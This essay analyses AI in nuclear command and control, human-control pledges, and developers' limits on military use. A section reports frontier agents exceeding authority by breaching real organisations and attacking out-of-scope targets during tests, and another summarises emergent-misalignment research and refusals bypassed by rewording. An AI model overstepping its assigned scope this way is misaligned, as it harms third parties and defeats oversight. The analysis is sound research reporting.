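Jack Shanahan oversaw Project Maven in its first years and then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so he is hardly an opponent of military AI. Shanahan (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that automated launch is the gravest danger but also well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He worries more about systems that nobody classifies as nuclear, such as Maven's image classifiers or a language model that helps staff analyse a mission. Their output can pass through several steps before reaching a president, who may not know that AI was involved.

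Suppose a classifier labels a truck as a missile launcher. An analyst includes the supposed launcher in a report, a language model summarises that report with many others, and an officer uses the summary to prepare a nuclear option. If each of the four steps is 95 percent reliable and nobody corrects earlier mistakes, the result is right only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴), even though people carry out two of the steps.

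Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants detailed studies of how AI in ordinary military systems could influence nuclear decisions, including tests in which teams try to make the systems fail. Some uses would then need restrictions or a ban. He considers today's language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, and he sees enormous risks in AI agents, which can act across networks without direct human intervention. But he expects AI to be valuable in warhead design, weapon safety and scientific work.

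Disclosing AI use would take little effort and would let leaders know what they are relying on. It would be less useful in a crisis. A president with eight minutes left to decide can't tell whether a briefing is wrong just from learning that a model helped write it. Disclosure would help more if staff used it beforehand to arrange a second source that did not depend on the same model.

Shanahan also wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. This is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's Senate testimony six months earlier about bringing AI into the nuclear systems, which Shanahan quotes for its promise that AI will remain subordinate to human authority. Shanahan may have meant AI with a formal role in the decision, which no government is known to have planned.

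### What the pledges cover

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made statements supporting human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's July 2026 survey. These seven states' statements cover different stages, though they look similar.

| Statement | Key words | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
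| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Critical actions | Implied | Critical actions |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Critical actions | Implied | Critical actions |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | Not stated |
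| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Implied | Yes |
| US report to the 2026 review conference | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Russian report to the 2026 review conference | Human judgment plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
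| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Pakistan, comment to the UN | "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | No | Supports the principle | Not stated |

The two 2022 texts are the most demanding, because they also cover actions that inform the decision. But they apply only to "critical" actions, a term they do not define. If a language model condenses 400 intelligence reports into a two-page summary and an officer reads the summary, a government could claim that a human was involved and that the summary was not critical. Shanahan notes that the paper by the three allies doesn't mention AI. He adds that an early draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained almost the same promise, but the final version left it out.

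The United States changed its wording slightly in 2026, dropping the phrase "all actions critical to" in its new report to the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, five states may have nuclear weapons and the other members renounce them. Without the phrase, the promise could extend beyond critical actions, but one human somewhere in the process might also be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of existing policy.

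The statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping is much narrower, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi, whose government spent years seeking the statement, says it is a win when two countries publish the same sentence after a meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. In a November 2025 white paper, China wrote more generally that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control.

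Section 1638 is the only one of these texts in a national law, though the quoted passage states a policy and sets no penalty. It focuses on how a nuclear order is carried out. Vaddi reads "positive human actions" as requiring more than the president's order, so a regional commander with delegated authority would also have to act. He thinks this goes beyond the other statements. The difference would matter if a president approved a broad strike plan and autonomous weapons then searched for the individual targets, which no American nuclear weapon can do today. One human decision at the start might satisfy the statement by Biden and Xi, but section 1638 appears to require more.

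McGuire thinks human control matters most at the first use of nuclear weapons, and he expects commanders to delegate many decisions after that, some of them perhaps to AI. He would still accept a clear prohibition on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems for the foreseeable future, because he thinks such weapons would add little military value.

Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy has a different emphasis. It promises "human political control" of the country's nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems, which allows AI in those systems. France's 2026 report only refers back to the paper France wrote with Britain and the United States.

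In October 2026, the Indian parliamentarian Manish Tewari told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). India's earlier statement had used "will" rather than "should" and had referred to "decisions regarding nuclear weapons", not only the decision to use them. The difference may be only the speaker's choice of words. Pakistan supports the principle and urges "all nuclear-weapon states" to endorse it. In the NPT, that term means the five recognised powers and excludes Pakistan, so the sentence commits Pakistan to less than it may seem to.

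### The United Nations resolution

Countries without nuclear weapons have tried to turn these separate promises into a common rule. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) names Mexico among the countries that proposed the resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025, resolution 80/23) "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies stating that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures.

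The resolution also lists dangers, including shorter response times, automation bias, hacking and "hallucinations", the false statements that language models present as fact. It acknowledges that AI might help verify disarmament. It does not define human control, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. United Nations records list the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The committee vote had been 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The same committee passed a broader resolution on military AI by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, so the nuclear subject clearly reduced support. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) write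 in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the nuclear resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained, and India and Pakistan probably did too.

The United States, Britain and France voted against a UN General Assembly resolution demanding human control, although each had already promised it. One plausible reason is that the resolution is broader than their own pledges. Those pledges cover "critical" actions, which the three states define themselves, while the resolution applies to the whole command system and links the subject to the elimination of nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank ORF, calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

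The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following session. No vote on a successor resolution appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Other forums achieved little in 2026. The NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). The national reports on human control therefore led to no joint commitment. On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned about AI in command and early-warning systems and called on nuclear states to ensure human control. All nine nuclear-armed countries stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

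In July, the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers about how to put the principle into practice. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September will cover nuclear use.

### Checking a promise about software

Past nuclear treaties limited things that other countries could count. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can look at a bomber. Software has no visible size, and its owner can copy or replace it within minutes.

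If Russia invited American inspectors into a command post, they would see an officer at a console with a button to approve or reject an alert. They could not tell whether the system would wait for the officer's decision, whether the officer had any independent information, or whether the same program would run the next day. To find out, they would need the code, the model's weights and a map of the system's connections. An enemy would need the same things to attack the system, so no government is likely to share them. Vaddi says that making the pledges real would require knowing how each military uses AI, which is a well-kept secret.

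Cryptography is a partial remedy. A government could compute a short digital fingerprint of its software and give it to the other side without revealing the software. If inspectors later recomputed the fingerprint and it matched, they would know the program had not changed. But they would not know what the program did, or whether the military was running a different one elsewhere.

The United States and Russia have made a nuclear promise before that neither could check. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could inspect the settings in the other's missiles, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement improved relations and slightly reduced the danger from an accidental launch, but it would barely have slowed a deliberate attack.

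Unlike detargeting, human control is something a government wants for its own weapons whatever its rivals do. A pledge to keep human control can therefore work without inspections if it changes what happens at home. An engineer can cite it when objecting to a design, and a parliament can ask how the armed forces are meeting it. This argument is strongest for automated launch, which hardly any leader wants, and weaker for decision support, where each side may believe that more AI gives it an advantage.

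Most proposals therefore aim for openness rather than proof. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Resolution 80/23 suggests that states publish their doctrines and voluntarily explain how they carry them out. Shanahan recommends talks between governments and between outside experts, which could at least produce agreement on what the terms mean. Reaching that agreement with Russia will be difficult, since it told the UN that it opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not define them.

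Countries could also reduce the damage from bad software without inspecting it. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange data on missile launches, but it never opened. An officer from either country who saw a false alarm could have asked a colleague from the other what had been launched. Neither side would have fully trusted the answer in a crisis, but it would have come from sensors and software that did not share the faults of the system that raised the alarm.

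## Why developers object to weapons and nuclear uses

The nuclear-armed states have promised human control but have not agreed on what it requires. This gives the people who build the software some influence, and engineers have argued since the 1940s about whether to use such influence.

### Earlier refusals

During the Second World War, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a paper he had written for the government. Wiener refused and published his reply. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He thought the atomic scientists had given unlimited power to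 the people they trusted least.

Wiener admitted that his refusal was largely a formality, because the government could supply the paper. Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility" in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist newspaper *Labor Action*.

He also wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and gave Americans no protection. That was a reasonable view of the German V-2, which could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. Later missiles could hit a single building, and interceptors now defend cities. Part of his moral case therefore depended on the technology of 1947, unlike his distrust of the people who would use it.

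Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory started in 1981. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked on the SAGE air-defence network. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes a debate among members over whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, preferred the technical argument. In 1984 he, Ornstein and Lucy Suchman criticised DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative on technical grounds. They wrote that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", so nobody should use them for decisions where an error could be devastating. The group also circulated David Parnas's papers against missile-defence software.

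People with different politics could agree on a technical argument, and this one drew on what CPSR's members knew best. But the argument lost much of its force when the Cold War ended. Membership fell from 3,100 in the late 1980s to 1,800 by 1995, and the group turned increasingly to online civil liberties. CPSR, which had named an award for Wiener, has since dissolved, according to Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*.

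In April 2018, some 3,000 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the company's work on Project Maven. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints their letter, which begins, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." Diane Greene, a Google executive, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories answered that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. More than a dozen employees resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the philosopher Peter Asaro. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) gives the number as dozens.

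That June, Google published AI principles that ruled out weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them. It said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Google could have claimed that even Maven complied with the "principal purpose" wording, because software that labels vehicles in drone footage mainly produces information. It dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

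### Never, or not yet

An objection of principle would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. A 2018 pledge makes this kind of objection, stating that the decision to take a human life "should never be delegated to a machine". More than 5,000 people have signed it, including Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon deal, tried to persuade senior colleagues to honour the pledge and quotes it at length in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

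On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make these systems more reliable and that it had not accepted. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital.

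Amodei added that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. Better models alone would not provide them, since somebody must also decide who may command the weapons and who checks those commanders. But he refuses autonomous weapons only for now. In an essay on AI's risks that The Decoder summarised, he drew absolute lines only at mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people.

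He doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the February statement. The reliability argument applies even more strongly to them, because an error rate that commanders might accept in a drone would be intolerable in a system that advises on nuclear war. CPSR wrote of a "fundamental limit" on reliability, which suggests that it did not expect better software to remove that limit.

Developers and their staff give several other reasons, and not all of them would lapse if models improved.

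| Reason | Would it lapse if models became reliable? |
|---|---|
| Current models make too many mistakes | Yes |
| A maker shares responsibility for what it makes | Only in part; accurate weapons still kill |
| Automated forces would carry out an unlawful order | No; they would carry it out more dependably |
| A race shortens everyone's decision time | No |
| Staff will leave | Only for staff whose objection is reliability |
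| Reputation and liability suffer | In part; there would be fewer accidents to answer for |
| Weapons training may harm a model's behaviour elsewhere | Only if developers learn to prevent the side effect |

### Machines that err and people who err

More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic's lawsuit with an amicus brief, a submission from people outside the case (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting" (quoted in Newswav, *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government*). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds that fully autonomous weapons would have difficulty telling civilians from combatants, partly because they miss subtle clues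 in people's behaviour.

But people make these mistakes too. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, and human reviewers left the school in Minab on a target list for years. If a crew misidentifies one target in ten and a machine one in twenty, insisting on the crew leads to more deaths.

The little public data available favours people over AI. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, Maven's classifiers did clearly worse than human analysts. But those classifiers are now old and are not frontier models. There appears to be no comparable public test of a frontier model choosing real targets.

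Average error rates also don't show whether errors happen separately or all at once. Suppose each of 1,000 crews has a 1 percent chance of mistaking an ambulance for an army truck. About ten will make that mistake, and the others can learn from it. If 1,000 weapons run the same model, they may all avoid the mistake until the enemy introduces a truck that resembles an ambulance, and then they may all make it on the same day.

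### Agents that exceeded their authority

Several frontier models also failed in 2026 by taking actions that nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates frontier models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

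Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute measured this kind of behaviour in a simulation. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 6.3 percent. OpenAI later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

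These incidents support Amodei's claim more directly than a misread photograph would, because a weapon has to stay inside its assigned area, attack only the permitted kinds of target and stop when told to. The institute's result also gives reason to doubt that the problem will lessen as models improve, since the newer model overstepped more often. But this is a single comparison of two models, and Astra may have been better at completing an attack that both attempted.

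The incidents are weaker evidence about weapons in general. They happened in cybersecurity tests, where the models' task was to break into computers, and no one has published a count of uneventful runs to compare with the real breaches. They are a reason not to let a frontier agent direct a group of drones. But a classifier in a missile's seeker can't break into anything, and the incidents don't show how often it would confuse two ships.

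### Responsibility for what others do

In 2018, Google employees wrote, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." One could answer that truck makers also supply armies, and few people blame them for how commanders use the trucks. A language model is at least as general-purpose as a truck, and many people stand between its developer and a strike.

In its 2018 principles, Google said it would consider how closely a technology was related to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building a custom one. By these criteria, a developer that adapts a model to rank targets bears more responsibility than one whose chatbot summarizes an officer's cables.

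If responsibility is the reason, however, it is odd to draw the line at full autonomy. Tech Justice Law's *TJL & Human Rights Organizations File Brief in Anthropic v. DOW* (2026) announces a brief in support of neither side, which argues that Anthropic's limit overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve may contribute to as many deaths as one that fires by itself. Amodei could reply that the officer might catch the model's errors, but that is an argument about reliability rather than responsibility, and at the pace of the Iran campaign the officer may have had little time to check. Developers may also not know what they have contributed to. Turner writes that Amodei still doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike.

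### People who can refuse

In an interview summarized in *Anthropic's CEO explains why he took on the Pentagon*, Amodei also argued that soldiers would refuse truly unconscionable orders, but that a few people, or even one, could command an army of ten million drones with nobody in it to refuse. The 2018 pledge likewise describes autonomous weapons as potential "instruments of violence and oppression".

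History only partly supports this faith in soldiers. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and most of those ordered to take part did so. A machine feels no anger or fear, and engineers could program it not to fire on people who surrender. But at My Lai a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and some of the villagers, got them out and reported the killing. Even one person who refuses can save lives or report what happened. An attack with 1,000 drones, with crews the size Ukraine uses now, would have several thousand potential witnesses.

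A programmed refusal is also less secure than a soldier's conscience, because whoever controls the software can delete it. A developer that made the refusal impossible to delete would hold a veto over military operations, which the Pentagon says it can't accept.

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that these weapons keep soldiers out of danger. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) replies that remotely controlled drones already do this, so autonomous weapons should be compared with those drones. A remote operator can still refuse to fire, but jamming can cut the operator's link, which is why Ukraine adopted terminal guidance.

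### Faster decisions on every side

The 2018 pledge calls autonomous weapons "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". If one side's software can find and attack the other side's missile launcher within five minutes, the other side has five minutes to decide whether to fire it, and will be tempted to automate that decision. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that people might not criticise a fast machine's decisions until it was too late to change them. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that won on points while sacrificing national survival. In one of Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 won on territory after using a nuclear weapon.

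One side's restraint doesn't oblige its rivals to slow down. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei accepted that adversaries may one day have fully autonomous weapons and that democracies may then need them. The pledge's signatories wanted international laws and treated their own refusal as a stopgap. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported on an attempt at a smaller agreement in February 2026, when employees of the two companies, in a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", asked their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms together. Even if all American AI developers refused, Russia, China and the defence firms that train their own classifiers would not be bound.

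### Staff, reputation and liability

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal. According to Fortune (2026), she objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to "lethal autonomy without human authorization". Nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed the joint letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported similar appeals by workers at Amazon and Microsoft.

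Employees risk much less by signing a letter than by leaving a job, and employers know it. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that in April about 600 employees asked Pichai to block classified work for the Pentagon. Google signed a classified deal anyway. Turner had judged that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might listen to ten who were hard to replace. Protest did have an indirect effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had left Maven and because its researchers were supporting Anthropic in court.

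The threat of resignations gives management a reason to refuse military work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. A company whose staff didn't object wouldn't have that reason. Damage to reputation is also a reason to refuse that doesn't show the work is wrong. Google employees warned in 2026 that a wrong decision would do "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business and role in the world", according to TechRadar's *Human lives are already being lost*. But the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic shows that refusing can also damage a business.

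Legal liability is probably a smaller concern in the United States than it seems. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from many lawsuits over design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about but the government did not. A model built for the general public may fail the first condition. The third gives developers a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to tell the Pentagon where their models are unreliable.

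### Could weapons training change a model?

Some researchers worry that training a model to help kill could make it behave worse in other work. Neither the 2018 letter nor Amodei's statement gives this as a reason, and the evidence for it is indirect.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. When the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

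The model seems to have learned something general from the apparent bad faith in its training examples, not only from the insecure code. Training a model to conceal or ignore civilian deaths might therefore do harm, while training that openly presents a task as lawful defence might not. No published experiment appears to have tested training a model for weapons work. The concern also doesn't arise when officers use an existing model without retraining it.

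### Who should decide

Pentagon officials object that such limits give a private company too much influence over government work, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Amodei accepts that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, defended a company's narrower right to refuse to sell its product for a particular use, in remarks that Turner recorded.

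Such a refusal interferes more with government when more companies join it. Anthropic refused alone, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the day after Amodei's statement. If every frontier developer refused, the government would have no one to buy from, and a few companies would have set a military policy that nobody voted for. The joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff sought something close to this industry-wide refusal. Critics say that a developer's refusal both usurps the government's role and achieves nothing, but a refusal usurps less of that role when the government can easily replace the supplier.

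Reason (2026) reported that Emil Michael answered fears of surveillance by saying that unconstitutional surveillance is already illegal, so the Pentagon would never do it. Amodei argued that the law has fallen behind, since the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements. The law on autonomous weapons is at least as weak. No American statute bans them in general, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on them. The employees who filed the brief argued that developers' limits are a vital safeguard until public law exists. This argument defends the limits as a temporary measure, and it would lose most of its force if Congress passed a law.

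Refusing also leaves the work to others, who may be less careful. Wiener had come to this view a year after his letter. *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948), an extract from his book *Cybernetics*, says that suppressing the new technology would only hand it to the most irresponsible engineers. Amodei's answer was to keep supplying everything outside his two exceptions. Similarly, Turner drafted 25 pages of proposed rules for Google that would have allowed missile defence, logistics and much intelligence work but required human control over each engagement. Partial refusal keeps a careful supplier involved if the customer accepts the limits.

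Better AI might also spare civilians, so withholding it could mean more civilian deaths. Software that checked the target list against other sources might have caught the error in Minab. That supports letting AI check targets, which Anthropic's two exceptions do not rule out, but it does not support letting AI fire. Greater accuracy can also encourage more strikes. If a headquarters hits 50 targets a day and 10 percent are mistakes, it makes five mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but raises the pace to 300 targets a day, the headquarters makes 15.

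## How developers write and enforce limits on military use

A developer that objects to a military use can forbid it in writing, train the model to refuse, run separate software that blocks requests, or keep the model on its own computers. How well these measures work depends on where the customer uses the model. If an engineer at a missile company asks Claude for guidance code over the internet, Anthropic can detect the request and close the account, but it can't see the same request from an officer on a classified network.

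### The public policy and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to everyone who uses Claude, including people who reach it through another company's product. Its weapons section forbids customers to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons". The new text explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The spring version, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces, already banned designing weapons, including nuclear ones. The rule covers ordinary homing missiles, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not.

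Anthropic also added a rule for dangerous equipment that Claude operates by itself. An operator must be able to monitor and stop the equipment, and it must remain safe if Claude disconnects. A drone that kept diving at its target after losing contact with Claude would also break this rule.

Anthropic monitors use of its commercial service and can warn a customer or slow, suspend or end their access. But its staff and software see the text of a request, which may not reveal the customer's purpose. Someone who asks for code to keep a drone's camera centred on a moving car could be filming a race or building a weapon.

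Governments can get different terms. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of possible military activity. An agency could therefore use Claude to help assess an enemy's missile forces, although the announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a help page dated March 2026, adds that all other restrictions remain, including those on "the design or use of weapons". ConductAtlas points out that the public has no regular way to learn which exceptions a government has received.

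### Did the Pentagon's terms allow weapons development?

Accounts conflict on whether Anthropic's contract terms allow weapons development. According to some reports of the appeals court's September 2026 opinion, the government terms allowed it. Emil Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid it, along with "battlefield management applications" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

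Part of the confusion comes from the existence of several sets of terms:

- The public policy bans weapons development.
- The terms that applied to the Pentagon in January 2026 were looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as examples of what they permitted. They banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
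- In the negotiations, Anthropic offered to drop every restriction except those two. This would have allowed weapons development as long as the work did not involve lethal autonomous warfare.

The court's examples of permitted uses don't include weapons development, but they are only examples. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the earlier terms prohibited the two disputed uses "among other things", so there were other bans, but it doesn't name them. The March help page is also inconclusive, because its list of continuing bans includes "malicious cyber operations", although the Pentagon's terms permitted offensive cyber operations. Either "malicious" excludes lawful military operations, or the page does not describe the Pentagon's terms.

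Michael was therefore right about the public policy but wrong if he meant the terms Anthropic offered in the negotiations. It is unclear whether the January terms allowed weapons development, because Anthropic does not appear to have published the text of the government addendum.

He may have been thinking of contractors, since he also complained that companies supporting the Pentagon couldn't use Claude for what the department needed. A missile maker with an ordinary commercial account has to follow the public policy. His phrase about battlefield management also matches the policy's 2025 version, which listed battlefield management applications among the forbidden ways of tracking people.

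### Refusals, classifiers and where the model runs

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for declining them. This gives the model a tendency to refuse, which rewording a request can overcome. Touchent's board-game version of a nuclear crisis did this with Claude Sonnet.

Models also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners found a solution. Anthropic trains Claude Gov, its models for national security customers, differently so that, for example, they will work with classified documents.

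Trained refusals are part of the model, so they remain when a customer installs it on a closed network. The appeals court accepted that training alone could constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

A safety classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and estimates whether they are harmful. On the commercial service, it can block an answer immediately. Claude Gov has a limited version that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything. Only the government can read the scores, so if officers repeatedly asked for something the contract forbids, the evidence might be in a log that Anthropic can't open.

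The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partners' platforms, such as Palantir's. Once a model is running there, Anthropic can't operate it, watch how people use it or enforce the policy. Anthropic can influence the model only before it is deployed, and the government tests each version before using it. So Anthropic had to ask Palantir whether Claude had played a part in the Maduro raid.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | On a closed network |
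|---|---|---|
| Policy or contract | Developer can find a breach and close the account | Developer must learn of a breach from someone else |
| Trained refusals | Developer can retrain the model at any time | Refusals remain, but the customer must install any update |
| Classifiers | Developer can block requests and review them | Only someone with access to the network can act on the results |

A device in the field, such as a drone's onboard computer, is even harder to supervise because it may have no connection for sending updates or collecting logs.

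A developer may see little of how a customer uses its services, even when it hosts the customer's data. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft began its review because of that report, and said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files.

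### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement as safer than its rivals' because it did not depend mainly on a usage policy. Its models would run only in the cloud, where OpenAI would run and update classifiers, not on "edge devices" such as computers inside drones. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company also promised to involve its own staff and said it was confident that the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's models to power autonomous weapons.

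OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is weaker than the company's "red line" on autonomous weapons. That red line, one of several reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, rules out, without exception, using its models to direct such weapons. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and forbids them to direct autonomous weapons independently only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Other high-stakes decisions likewise need human approval only if existing rules already require it.

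Since neither American law nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons in general, the wording adds little, as some examples show:

| Use | Under existing US rules | What the contract's wording adds |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that selects its own targets, with senior approval | Allowed | Nothing |
| A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve | Allowed | Nothing |
| A model that summarises warning data for a nuclear commander | Allowed | Nothing |
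| A model that orders a nuclear launch by itself | Forbidden, because only the president can give the order | Repeats the ban |

The contract could still have some effect, because if the Pentagon broke its own directive, it might also break a promise to OpenAI, which could then end the deal. The contract would be less useful if the Pentagon waived a requirement, as the directive sometimes allows.

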